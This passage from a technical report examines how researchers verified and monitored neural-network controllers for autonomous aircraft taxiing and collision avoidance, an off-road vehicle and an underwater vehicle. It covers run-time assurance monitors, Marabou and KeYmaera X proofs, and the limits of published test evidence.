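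| True heading | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Overall, the network chose the correct heading for 70 percent of the images and the correct position band for 62 percent. When the aircraft pointed to the right, the network chose the correct heading only 52 percent of the time and chose "left" 11 percent of the time.

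At each step, the model draws an estimate at random according to these frequencies. The controller responds by steering the aircraft straight or turning it, and the aircraft moves to a new position band or heading. PRISM, a program for analyzing systems with random behavior, then computes the probability that the aircraft eventually turns more than 35 degrees away from the line or strays more than 8 meters from it, which would take it off the taxiway. The 8-meter limit is much looser than the 1.5 meters that Boeing gave the Berkeley team.

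For example, suppose the aircraft in the model starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. Given the published frequencies, it continues straight with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and turns left with probability 0.12. After a right turn, it is to the right of the line and pointing right. It then has a 3.7 percent chance of mistakenly turning right again, which would take it past 35 degrees. The probability that the aircraft fails within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 percent.

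An aircraft that failed this often would be useless, but the failure rate probably reflects the coarse grid more than TaxiNet. An estimate just across the border between two bands counts as a full error, and a single turn can move the aircraft a whole band to the side.

The analysis also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. Afternoon shadows, for example, would make a table based on morning images wrong by 2 pm. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for the limited number of images by computing confidence intervals. PRISM could analyze 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, but computing the intervals took more than two hours for anything beyond four steps.

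They also added a guard that checks the network's neuron values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. About 82 percent of the images pass this check. When one fails, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after several failures in a row. The guard lowered the computed probability of an accident, and the system rarely aborted in the model. But the model treats each new picture as independent, so the probability of three failures in a row is only 0.6 percent. Two pictures taken moments apart are nearly identical, so on a real taxiway a second failure would often follow the first.

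Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, left the network out of the analysis and computed which sequences of estimates would keep the modeled aircraft safe. Proving that TaxiNet always produces such sequences would complete the argument, but they consider this infeasible because the network is too complex and no one can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the result as a run-time monitor that rejects dangerous sequences. A monitor that receives only the estimates, and not the true position, has to be stricter and reject any sequence that would be unsafe for some possible position.

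### Collins Aerospace's monitors

Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, did not try to verify the network. Darren Cofer, who led the project, explained in a talk that developers of aircraft software have to show that it does what its requirements call for and nothing else. He said they cannot show this for a network because nothing in its code corresponds to a particular requirement. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) proposed letting the network steer while verified software around it keeps any unexpected behavior from becoming dangerous.

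The design has four monitors. Three of them estimate the aircraft's position without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centerline with traditional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When both of the others are unavailable |
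| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To decide when the network may resume after an intervention |

The inertial monitor is the last resort because its errors grow quickly. An undetected acceleration error of 0.01 meters per second squared becomes a position error of half a meter after ten seconds and 4.5 meters after thirty.

A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. The contingency manager uses that estimate to command normal, slow or halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down helps because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. An aircraft pointing 5 degrees off course and braking at 2 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop from 10 meters per second, and drifts 2.2 meters sideways. From 5 meters per second, it drifts only about half a meter. Slowing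 also gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard.

For the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, Collins Aerospace made the network deliberately defective by training one version only on morning images and running it at 4 pm, and training another only on afternoon images and running it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides show individual runs but no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliably.

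Software tools generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both were correct. The team also checked a model of the whole architecture, in which each component guarantees certain behavior as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. These proofs establish that the system responds correctly to the position estimates it receives, but not that the estimates are right.

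### The standard behind the design

Collins based its architecture on the 2017 edition of ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is not limited to unmanned aircraft and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. Control engineers had proposed the underlying idea in 1998 under the name "simplex architecture".

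In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain how the revised standard works. They belonged to the group that wrote it, which included members from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration and the German Aerospace Center. The standard surrounds the untrusted part, called the "complex function", with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more trusted backups called recovery functions.

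The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's task would require. If a steering error could be catastrophic, all three must meet the strictest level, even though the network does not have to. Every condition in which the complex function operates also requires a monitor that can detect the function's misbehavior and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for a condition, the designers must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

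If a taxiing aircraft's GPS failed while snow covered the centerline, for example, only the inertial monitor would still work, and it would soon become too inaccurate. The coverage rule would then require the network to stop steering, even if its estimates were good.

In return, the standard is meant to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the certification. This would be useful for a network like TaxiNet, whose behavior changed unexpectedly when it was retrained.

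### Can the monitor be simpler than the network?

Cofer acknowledged that it may not be possible to build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. If they are just as hard to verify, his architecture only moves the verification problem from the network to those components.

For taxiing, the backup is easy, because the aircraft can brake. The monitors are harder to justify, because if GPS and traditional computer vision can locate the aircraft well enough to catch the network's mistakes, they could perhaps steer it too. The best answer is probably that monitoring requires less precision. The network has to follow the line to within 1.5 meters, while a monitor only has to notice that the aircraft is approaching the edge of the runway. But then the architecture assures only that the aircraft stays on the runway, and meeting Boeing's requirement still depends on the network.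 A backup is harder to provide in the air, where an aircraft cannot just stop. Cofer reports in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that Collins later tested run-time assurance in flight with a collision-avoidance network.

The Berkeley group, by contrast, trained its monitor too. For *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues ran 500 simulations of TaxiNet and used the results to build a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a prediction. The tree predicts whether the aircraft is about to stray more than 2.5 meters from the line and, if so, hands control to a stand-in for a human pilot. A version that used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the shadow was visible.

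Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the line near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where long black skid marks cover the paint. Once the monitor also received information about skid marks, it switched to the safe controller there and returned control to the network afterward. Fremont and colleagues had tried a tire mark a year earlier, found its effect negligible and dropped it from their tests. A monitor cannot learn to react to a factor that its training simulations leave out.

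Torfah and colleagues acknowledge that such monitors lack the hard guarantees of monitors derived from a specification. They still prefer them to monitors that never miss a danger, which tend to raise so many alarms that people ignore them. However, they did tune their decision tree to miss fewer dangers, accepting more false alarms as a result. A decision tree is at least small enough for an engineer to read, unlike TaxiNet.

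### The live exercise

At the end of Phase 1, teams from Berkeley, Collins and the contractor SGT tried their tools on Boeing's small test aircraft. According to DARPA, the software detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing and steered around it. When the testers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Part of this software, which DARPA calls an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, recognizes abnormal inputs and chooses a safe response.

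The exercise showed that the monitors and backup responses could work on a real aircraft, with its sensors and brakes, which was an advance on testing in a simulator. DARPA wrote that the technologies were capable of "provably enhancing system safety". This is true only in a narrow sense, because the researchers had proved properties of the switching logic, but no one had proved that TaxiNet's estimates were correct.

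The live runs could not make up for this. DARPA does not say how many there were, but even 100 runs without a failure would establish, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was no higher than 3 percent. Stopping when the camera is blocked also does not show that the network can interpret a clear picture. In the Berkeley simulations, TaxiNet failed on cloudless afternoons, when the camera was unobstructed and the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway.

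## Boeing's collision-avoidance network in flight

After the taxiing experiments, Boeing and Collins Aerospace tried run-time assurance in the air. Boeing trained a neural network to steer one airplane around another and demonstrated it on a real aircraft in 2021. Software from Collins and the Kestrel Institute checked the network's plans and could replace them with plans from a backup. Engineers from Boeing and Collins later analyzed a version of the network with Marabou and found situations where it steers the wrong way.

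### The planner

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network and acknowledges DARPA's funding. The network is meant to keep two aircraft apart horizontally in airspace where no controller or procedure does so. The airplane has to leave its route, pass the other aircraft (the intruder) at a safe distance, and return to the route.

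The network has only eight inputs: the speed and heading of each aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the goal, a point farther along the route. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts the network to earn more reward. The simulator reduced the problem to two points moving over a flat square, 20 kilometers on a side, in steps of one second. It gave these rewards:

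| Outcome of an encounter | Reward |
|---|---|
| The aircraft come closer than 1,000 meters | -100 |
| They stay apart, but the airplane misses its route | -10 |
| They stay apart and the airplane returns to its route | 100 |

Most randomly chosen pairs of flights never come near each other, so the researchers started both aircraft on a circle and pointed them at its center. Training ran for about a million encounters, or three years of simulated flying.

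The test airplane was a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. The simulated aircraft could turn at up to 3 degrees per second, while the Caravan can turn at 5. Osipychev and colleagues chose conservative limits so that the real airplane could follow any path the network produced. They also assumed that the intruder never changes course and that the network has perfect information about the position and motion of both aircraft, neither of which is always true in real airspace.

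When the researchers connected the network's commands directly to the airplane's controls, the airplane's path oscillated because the simulator did not match the airplane exactly and the network's successive commands were not smooth. They therefore had the software run the network and the simulator together, in one-second steps, to produce a complete plan before the airplane starts to maneuver. The plan has 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, of which the network generates the first 19 and the last comes from the original route. Computing the plan takes less than 60 milliseconds. The airplane's existing controller then flies it, correcting small errors.

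This design also helps with assurance, because a monitor can examine an avoidance plan before the airplane flies any of it. TaxiNet's estimates affected the steering immediately, so a monitor had to catch mistakes while the aircraft was already responding to them.

In a simulation of more than 10,000 random encounters, the airplane avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because Osipychev and colleagues do not report how many of the encounters would have been safe without any maneuver. The training results suggest that conflicts were harder to resolve than 98 percent implies. The network averaged 75 points per training encounter, so if the score consisted only of the three rewards above, it succeeded in 77 to 88 percent of them. Part of the difference from 98 percent may come from the random actions that the training algorithm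 takes to explore.

In most of the 2 percent that failed, the airplane had started so close to the intruder that a conflict was probably unavoidable. Osipychev and colleagues still considered the number of failures relatively high. They wrote that the planner should not operate without a safety layer on top.

### From alert to maneuver

A block diagram by Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows this safety layer. The intruder, a second Boeing test aircraft, reported its position by ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft regularly broadcasts its own satellite-derived position by radio. The rest of the system worked as follows:

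1. The detect-and-avoid function compares the positions of the two aircraft and raises an alert if they are heading for a conflict.
2. The network and a separate backup planner each produce an avoidance plan.
3. Collins's monitor predicts where the intruder will fly, and where the Caravan will fly under each of the two plans.
4. The monitor assesses whether the aircraft would stay far enough apart.
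5. A plan selector from Kestrel accepts the network's plan or switches to the backup plan.
6. The autonomous executive, the software in charge of the flight, carries out the selected plan.

The monitor and the selector need different kinds of evidence. As on the taxiing aircraft, the selector is logic derived from a formal specification. A proof can show, for example, that it never picks a plan the monitor has rejected when the other plan is acceptable, but such a proof can't show that the monitor's forecasts are correct.

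Forecasts become less accurate further into the future. If the intruder flies at 60 meters per second and the monitor's estimate of its heading is wrong by 3 degrees, the predicted position is off by about 310 meters after 100 seconds and by more than 1,250 meters after 400 seconds, the full length of a plan. The error at 400 seconds is larger than the separation the network was trained to keep, so the system cannot rely on a single check at the start. According to Osipychev and colleagues, a monitor can track how far the flight has departed from the prediction, and then request a new plan or switch to the backup.

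Cofer conceded in 2020 that a monitor may be as hard to verify as the network it watches. Collision avoidance is a favorable case because checking a plan is much easier than making one. The monitor has to find the smallest distance between two predicted paths, which it can do with ordinary geometry and without a trained model.

The sensors are a weaker point. The taxiing aircraft had three ways of estimating its position without the network, but Cofer's diagram shows only ADS-B as a source for the intruder's position. If that position is wrong, the network, the backup planner and the monitor can all be wrong at once, and none of them would detect an intruder that does not broadcast.

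If the backup planner can produce a safe plan, the airplane may not need the network. Osipychev and colleagues argue that a trained network suits small, fast aircraft that cannot carry a computer powerful enough to plan a path in flight, and that having different kinds of planners reduces risk. The argument about computing power does not hold here, because the aircraft has to carry the backup planner as well. The network would still be worthwhile if it found shorter detours, or if the backup were crude but needed little computing power. Neither Osipychev and colleagues nor Cofer compares the two planners.

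### Flights and simulations

The 2021 demonstration took place at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake in Washington State. Osipychev and colleagues report that it produced flight data, but their results come from simulation. They examined four encounters in detail, in which the intruder crossed from the left, crossed from the right, approached head-on or flew the same course. In all four, the airplane's controller compensated for differences between the simplified simulator and the vehicle's actual dynamics. These results seem to come from Boeing's more detailed simulator, since the paper leaves analysis of the flight data to a later publication.

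Cofer's slides list four kinds of test for the complete system with its monitor:

- **Normal operation**, with various encounter geometries.
- **A moving weather cell**, which the airplane had to avoid as well as the intruder.
- **An intentionally defective network**, which gave the monitor bad plans to reject.
- **Replanning**, in which the system requests a new plan so that the monitor can assess a longer stretch of the flight.

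The slides do not separate flight tests from simulated ones. The weather cell was presumably simulated even if the airplane was flying, because testers cannot control when a storm occurs.

The network that Osipychev and colleagues describe has inputs for only one intruder. In the weather test, it could therefore have planned a path around the other aircraft and through the storm, unless the engineers had changed the network or presented the weather cell to it as an intruder. Only a monitor that had the cell's location could have rejected such a plan.

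If the normal network fails in 2 percent of encounters, testers would need about 50 encounters on average to see one failure, and even then the monitor might have no good plan to switch to. With the defective network, they could watch the monitor intervene whenever they wanted. But a deliberate defect is usually obvious, so this kind of test provides little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a plan that is only slightly unsafe.

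Both accounts omit the most useful figures: the number of flights and encounters, the distances between the aircraft, how often the monitor intervened, and how many of its interventions were false alarms. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts could work together on a real airplane, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would fail.

### The Marabou analysis

In 2023, Cofer, Osipychev and Cong Liu published an analysis of the avoidance network using Marabou, which proves a property of a network or finds an input that violates it. They chose one of several networks that Boeing had trained. It differed in some respects from the planner described above:

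| | Planner described by Osipychev and colleagues | Network analyzed with Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2, with 256 neurons each | 2, with 64 neurons each |
| Aircraft speeds in training | 50–100 meters per second | 50–70 meters per second |
| Minimum separation | 1,000 meters | 2,000 meters |

The smaller network controls only the turn rate, up to 3 degrees per second in either direction, while the airplane's speed stays fixed. It has eight inputs and about 4,800 trained parameters, roughly a third as many as an ACAS Xu network. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev write that this network had flown in a controlled test with two light airplanes.

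The researchers had to remove the network's final tanh, which Marabou did not support at the time, and check the value that enters it, as the Imperial team had done with a sigmoid. Marabou also accepted only linear constraints on inputs, but three of the network's inputs are related by a sine. The researchers therefore fixed the angle to the goal in each analysis, so each proof covers only that angle.

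#### Crossing the separation limit

Ideally, a proof would show that the two aircraft never come within 2,000 meters of each other, but that would require closed-loop verification over a whole encounter. Liu and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether the network can let the distance shrink when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 meters apart and a different turn would have prevented it.

Let b be the direction to the intruder, measured clockwise from the Caravan's nose, and let r be the intruder's heading relative to the Caravan's. Let w be the angle the Caravan turns during the next second, with right turns positive. If both aircraft fly at speed v, the distance between them changes at the rate

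v cos(b - r) - v cos(b - w)

If the intruder is on the right, this is negative exactly when w is greater than r. The cosines drop out, leaving a linear condition that Marabou can handle.

Suppose both aircraft fly at 60 meters per second and the intruder is directly to the right, on a heading 2 degrees to the left of the Caravan's. If the Caravan flies straight, the distance shrinks by about 2 meters in the next second. If it turns left by 3 degrees, the distance grows by about 1 meter. If the headings converged by 10 degrees, the distance would shrink whatever the network did, because the Caravan can turn by only 3 degrees in a second. Liu and colleagues excluded such cases by considering only relative headings between -3 and 3 degrees.

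They tried a range of intruder directions between 0 and 180 degrees, and Marabou found a violation for every one. They attribute the violations to training encounters that rarely reached these critical conditions, which gave the network little chance to learn what to do there. The reward may also have contributed. In the scheme that Osipychev and colleagues describe, missing the required separation by a meter is penalized as heavily as a collision, so the network gets no reward for keeping a bad situation from getting worse.

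The property is very strict. In the example, a left turn of 1 degree per second would violate it, although the aircraft would lose only about a meter of separation before they began to move apart. A right turn of 3 degrees per second would also violate it and would bring the aircraft about 5 meters closer in the first second and more in each second after that, but Marabou gives the same result for both turns.

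In one violation Cofer shows, the Caravan does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance, which looks more serious than a slow turn. If this example comes from the analysis above, the two headings differ by less than 3 degrees, so the aircraft would be flying in nearly the same direction and slowly converging, not meeting head-on as "incoming" might suggest.

#### Six encounters

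Liu and colleagues also described six situations in which they thought the right response was clear:

| Situation | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Intruder approaching head-on | Turn |
| Intruder overtaking from behind | Turn |
| Intruder alongside, flying in the same direction | Do not turn toward it |
| Intruder alongside, flying in the opposite direction | Do not turn toward it |
| Intruder close, approaching from the right | Turn left |
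| Intruder far away | Stay on course, without strong turns |

In all six cases, the Caravan starts on its planned route. The network met the expectation in only one, which appears to be the case where the intruder flies alongside in the same direction. According to Cofer's slides, the Caravan always turns away from such an intruder when it is closer than 2,750 meters.

This proof can be consistent with the violations at 2,000 meters, where the aircraft were also flying in nearly the same direction. The proof covers a Caravan that is on its route, while the analysis of the separation limit can include one that has left it. When the Caravan is off its route, the network may steer it back toward the goal even if the intruder is on that side.

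Some of the five failures are more dangerous than others. A strong turn away from a distant intruder wastes time and fuel, but a failure to turn when another aircraft is approaching head-on could be fatal. Each verdict shows only that at least one input in the stated range produces the wrong response, not how common such inputs are or whether the network would give the right response a second later.

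#### Small changes in the inputs

In the last analysis, which concerned robustness, Liu and colleagues picked five arbitrary situations and asked how far the inputs could change before the network switched between left and right turns. In one situation, changing the inputs by no more than 0.02 on their normalized scale was enough to turn a strong left turn into a right turn.

Any smooth controller that sometimes turns left and sometimes right has to switch between them, so a change of direction is not necessarily a fault. A sudden reversal from a strong turn is more worrying, since the airplane could swing back and forth. If the distance scale covers 20 kilometers, 0.02 corresponds to 400 meters. That is far more than an ordinary satellite positioning error, but an airplane flying at 60 meters per second covers it in about seven seconds. Waypoints 20 seconds apart would probably smooth out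 some of the swings.

An unstable response does not always lead to a collision. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) examined other collision-avoidance networks and found that they were not always robust to small input changes but never led to a collision in closed-loop analysis. The Marabou analysis of Boeing's network does not come with an equivalent closed-loop proof.

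### The defects and the monitor

Cofer had proposed his architecture in 2020 to contain defects of this kind. The Marabou analysis confirmed that a network that had flown had such defects. The demonstration gave some evidence that the architecture can contain them, since the team had tested the monitor with a defective network.

The monitor would probably catch many of the errors that Marabou found. It checks the whole predicted path, so if a plan turned toward a nearby intruder, the monitor would detect that the two aircraft would come too close, and the selector could reject the plan. The main advantage of a monitor over a list of known faults is that it works even if the engineers don't know about the defect. It would be less reliable if the intruder turned after the monitor had accepted a plan, because the Caravan might already be near the separation limit and have little time to replan.

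Liu and colleagues could have tested this directly by starting a simulation from each of Marabou's counterexamples with the monitor switched on. This would have shown which defects lead to a loss of separation and which of those the monitor catches, but neither their analysis nor Cofer's slides report such a test. They proposed using the counterexamples to improve the network, by training it on the correct response to each one or by starting new training encounters from them.

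Improving the network is worthwhile even with a good monitor, because the backup planner can fail too. If the backup fails once in every 1,000 uses and has to take over in 2 percent of encounters, the whole system fails about once in 50,000 encounters. If it has to take over in 20 percent, the system fails ten times as often. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) likewise cautions that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

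The backup planner also cannot prevent every conflict. Osipychev and colleagues attributed most of the network's simulated failures to starting positions from which a conflict was probably inevitable. In those cases, a monitor would correctly reject the network's plan, but the backup planner could not produce a safe one either. Only an earlier alert or a change of altitude might help, and the network's two-dimensional simulator did not include altitude changes.

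Boeing continued to use the Caravan as its demonstrator for autonomous flight. In *Airspace Autonomy* in September 2024, Boeing's chief engineer for autonomy, Chidambaram (2024), listed mid-air collision avoidance among the aircraft's six advanced capabilities, along with functions such as automatic landing and avoiding collisions while taxiing. Chidambaram still described verifying machine learning as "a significant challenge".

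## The Army ground vehicle and the Northrop Grumman underwater vehicle

The program's other two testbeds were an off-road vehicle from the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center and an underwater vehicle from Northrop Grumman. Researchers published less about them than about Boeing's aircraft, and nearly all the published figures come from simulation. DARPA reported in January 2020 that teams had successfully demonstrated their tools on both vehicles, but gave no measurements.

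### HRL's toolkit and the MRZR

HRL Laboratories, a research company jointly owned by Boeing and General Motors, led the work on the ground vehicle and contributed the Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit (ExACT). In HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018), principal investigator Michael Warren explains that engineers start by writing down the driving algorithm, a safety requirement such as not skidding off the road, and a model of the vehicle's physics. They then prove that a vehicle following the algorithm cannot violate the requirement. The proof depends on assumptions about things like friction and tire condition, so a monitor on the vehicle checks whether they still hold.

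The vehicle was a Polaris MRZR that already drove itself, thanks to an earlier project on autonomy for foot soldiers. HRL and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to replace its path-following software with a neural network. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* that the existing software did not always follow complex paths accurately, was typically limited to fairly low speeds and felt "somewhat robotic" to its users.

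### What the proof covered

The planned path is a series of waypoints, each specifying a location, a heading, a maximum speed and a margin of error. A waypoint is feasible if the vehicle can reach it from its current state, given how sharply the vehicle can turn.

Suppose the vehicle's tightest turn has a radius of 5 meters, a value the team used in one of its examples. The vehicle is driving north, and its next waypoint is 2 meters to the left of its line of travel and also requires it to head north. The vehicle has to turn left and then right, which takes at least 6 meters of forward travel, so a waypoint only 5 meters ahead is infeasible.

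Kopylov and colleagues express this using the centers of the two tightest circles the vehicle can drive, one on its left and one on its right. In the example, the vehicle starts on its left circle and has to finish on the right circle of the waypoint. It can switch smoothly between them only if their centers are at least two radii, or 10 meters, apart. The centers are 8 meters apart sideways, so they must be at least √(10² - 8²) = 6 meters apart in the forward direction. When the team used ordinary positions and velocities instead, the formulas were so large that attempts to simplify them with a computer algebra program took hours.

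With these centers, the team defined a set of "safe" states, from which the waypoint is feasible, and proved two theorems:

- If the vehicle is in a safe state and takes a safe action, it stays in a safe state.
- In every safe state, the vehicle has either arrived or has at least one safe action available.

The team built the proofs in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof. The work took several person-months, and Kopylov and colleagues believe it was the largest safety proof yet completed with that program. The theorems hold for an unlimited time, while the results from NNV and Verisig cover a fixed number of control steps.

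Here, "safe" means only that the vehicle can still reach its waypoint, not that its path is free of obstacles. The planner, a separate piece of software, is responsible for setting waypoints that avoid obstacles, and the team had no verified planner. The theorems as stated also do not guarantee that the vehicle arrives, since a vehicle that stops in a safe state remains in one.

The neural network does not appear in the proof. The tool ModelPlex turns the proof into a monitor that checks each action the network proposes and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The check consists of a few inequalities, so it takes almost no computing time. Some of the same researchers had already built a similar monitor for a simpler task that did not specify the vehicle's heading. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested that monitor with several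 controllers in the simulator AirSim and left real hardware to future work.

Kopylov and colleagues simplified their model by treating the vehicle as a point that moves on flat, even ground, can change its steering instantly and can react at any moment. Flat ground is a strong assumption for an off-road vehicle, but the assumption about steering caused problems first.

### From the model to the real vehicle

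The team trained the network in a simulator with a simple vehicle model that assumed instant steering, where it reached more than 99 percent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. The real MRZR responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, and the network drove it poorly. The planner also generated waypoints that the team's definition classed as infeasible, and the network had never trained on any. The definition was too strict, so the team relaxed it, proved the theorems again and retrained the network. For later training, the team used a more accurate simulator that Carnegie Mellon had calibrated to the MRZR.

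The resulting controller appeared to perform well in practice, but the verified monitor still assumed instant steering, and the real vehicle did not match that model closely enough. Kopylov and colleagues had tested the monitor successfully in the simple simulator, but wrote that it was "not yet applicable to the real vehicle". The network therefore drove the MRZR without the protection that the proof was supposed to provide. The paper cites work from July 2021, so the problem remained about a year and a half after DARPA announced the results of Phase 1.

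DARPA's account of Phase 1 mentions a different monitor, which measures how far the vehicle's behavior departs from the mathematical model. This kind of monitor uses the current state and command to predict what the vehicle will do, then compares the prediction with what it does. For example, if the vehicle is moving at 2 meters per second around a circle with a 5-meter radius, the model predicts that it will turn 11.5 degrees in half a second. If the steering responds slowly and the vehicle turns only 5 degrees, the monitor registers a difference of 6.5 degrees.

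A large difference is a warning that the proof no longer applies, but it does not indicate what the vehicle should do instead. Since the MRZR did not steer as the model assumed, such a monitor would presumably have raised many alarms unless its threshold was high. DARPA does not give the threshold or the number of alarms.

### The lidar test

In its Phase 1 evaluation, HRL first used its tools to identify situations in which an AI system would behave unexpectedly, and confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behavior. The researchers then put their software on the MRZR, which had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. To find the obstacles, a learned component classified the vehicle's lidar points as "ground" or "non-ground".

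This task, called ground-plane segmentation, requires the software to estimate the surface of the ground and then measure how far each point rises above it. Measuring height from the wheels instead would cause errors on hills. On a 10 percent slope, the ground 5 meters ahead is 50 centimeters higher than the wheels, so a vehicle that treated every point more than 30 centimeters above its wheels as an obstacle would stop for the hill. Mistaking ground for an obstacle makes the vehicle brake or swerve for no reason, while mistaking an obstacle for ground may cause a collision.

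DARPA wrote that HRL had verified that its approach satisfied "mathematical correctness properties", without naming any. One useful property might be that every point well above the estimated surface counts as an obstacle. But even a proof of that would not help if the surface estimate was wrong or the lidar received no return from a dark or shiny object. Verisig's racing car crashed for a similar reason.

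DARPA also reported "significant performance improvements over a baseline system", but it did not identify the baseline, the measure or the size of the improvement. HRL Laboratories added only, in a later notice, that it had tested ExACT on the vehicle.

The nearest thing to a published comparison concerns path following, not lidar. Army evaluators told Kopylov and colleagues that the network kept closer to the planned path than the existing controller did and usually drove more smoothly around obstacles, and that the planner got stuck less often. They said the old controller felt robotic, while the network felt like a student driver, sometimes accelerating too aggressively and not feeling sufficiently in control at high speed. These comments are encouraging, but the researchers describe them as anecdotal, and no published figure appears to support DARPA's claim about the lidar.

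### The underwater vehicle's mission

Northrop Grumman's vehicle had to inspect a pipe or cable on the seafloor without a map of the area while avoiding obstacles. According to DARPA, the learning-enabled component could navigate with only basic guidance, whereas an operator previously had to write detailed instructions, and it could combine what would typically be several missions into one. DARPA wrote that this significantly reduced the time and energy the mission required, but again gave no figures.

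Remote supervision is difficult because radio signals, including those from navigation satellites, barely penetrate seawater, so the vehicle has to detect on its own that a thruster has failed or that its sonar images make no sense. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how the researchers divided the mission into parts, including battery management, fault handling and run-time monitoring. A behavior tree, a hierarchy of rules for choosing the next action, manages the mission plan. It might direct the vehicle to follow the pipe unless an obstacle is ahead, and to surface if the battery runs low.

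Vanderbilt's toolchain ALC, short for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems, holds this work together. Besides data collection, training and verification, engineers use it to model the vehicle's architecture and deploy the software. Johnson (2024), who leads the Vanderbilt group behind NNV, describes it in his slides *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* as also covering assurance and run-time monitoring. Having all of this in one place is useful because a retrained network needs fresh evidence, and engineers can easily lose track of which version an old test or proof applies to. ALC itself does not make a network safer, however. That depends on the methods that engineers run inside it, most of which the researchers tested only on simulated vehicles:

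| Method | Purpose | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop verification | Prove that the vehicle avoids an obstacle | Simplified model, compared with a simulator |
| Assurance monitor | Detect unfamiliar inputs | Apparently in simulation |
| ReSonAte | Estimate risk during the mission | Simulation |
| Real-time reachability | Predict danger after a fault | Simulation |
| Sonar segmentation analysis | Prove that small changes to an image do not alter its labels | Real sonar images |

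### Proving obstacle avoidance on a simplified model

In *Case Study: Safety Verification of an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020) used NNV's star sets to analyze a network that steers around obstacles. The network has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Its inputs are the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle would come to it on its present course. The full simulator was too complicated to verify, so the researchers replaced most of it:

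- A small network stood in for the forward-looking sonar.
- Another network stood in for the function that turns the controller's outputs into commands for heading and speed.
- A two-dimensional linear model with eight variables, which the researchers fitted to recorded maneuvers of the simulated vehicle, stood in for the vehicle and its low-level controller.

On a test route, the linear model's position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 meters on average. The researchers considered this small for a vehicle that is 2 meters long and travels at about 1.5 meters per second. The obstacle was a box with 1-meter edges, and the vehicle had to stay at least 2 meters from its center.

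The team analyzed four scenarios. The distances in this table follow from the published coordinates and headings:

| Scenario | Distance to obstacle at the start | Closest approach if the vehicle held its course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 m | 8.2 m | Proved safe, past the obstacle after 24 s |
| 2 | 49 m | 0.4 m | Proved safe, past the obstacle after 30 s |
| 3 | 17 m | 3.6 m | No answer, computed set reached the unsafe zone at 11 s |
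| 4 | 31 m | 3.7 m | Proved safe, never closer than 12 m |

Scenario 2 is the most convincing, because the vehicle would have hit the box if it had not turned. Scenario 3 is puzzling, because Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues describe the vehicle as heading toward the obstacle, but by their own coordinates it would have met the requirement without turning. One of the published starting ranges for this scenario runs from -0.0443 to +0.0441, about 440 times as wide as the others. The upper bound is probably a misprint for -0.0441. If the analysis used the same wrong number, that could explain why the tool found no answer.

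In the other starting ranges, each variable can differ by only 0.0001 in either direction, so each proof covers little more than a single simulation. The proofs also leave little room for error in the model. If the vehicle's position is measured at its center, a vehicle pointing at a corner of the box from 2 meters away has only about 0.3 meters of clearance, half the average error of the linear model. A proof that the modeled vehicle stays just outside the limit would therefore not rule out a collision, even in the original simulator.

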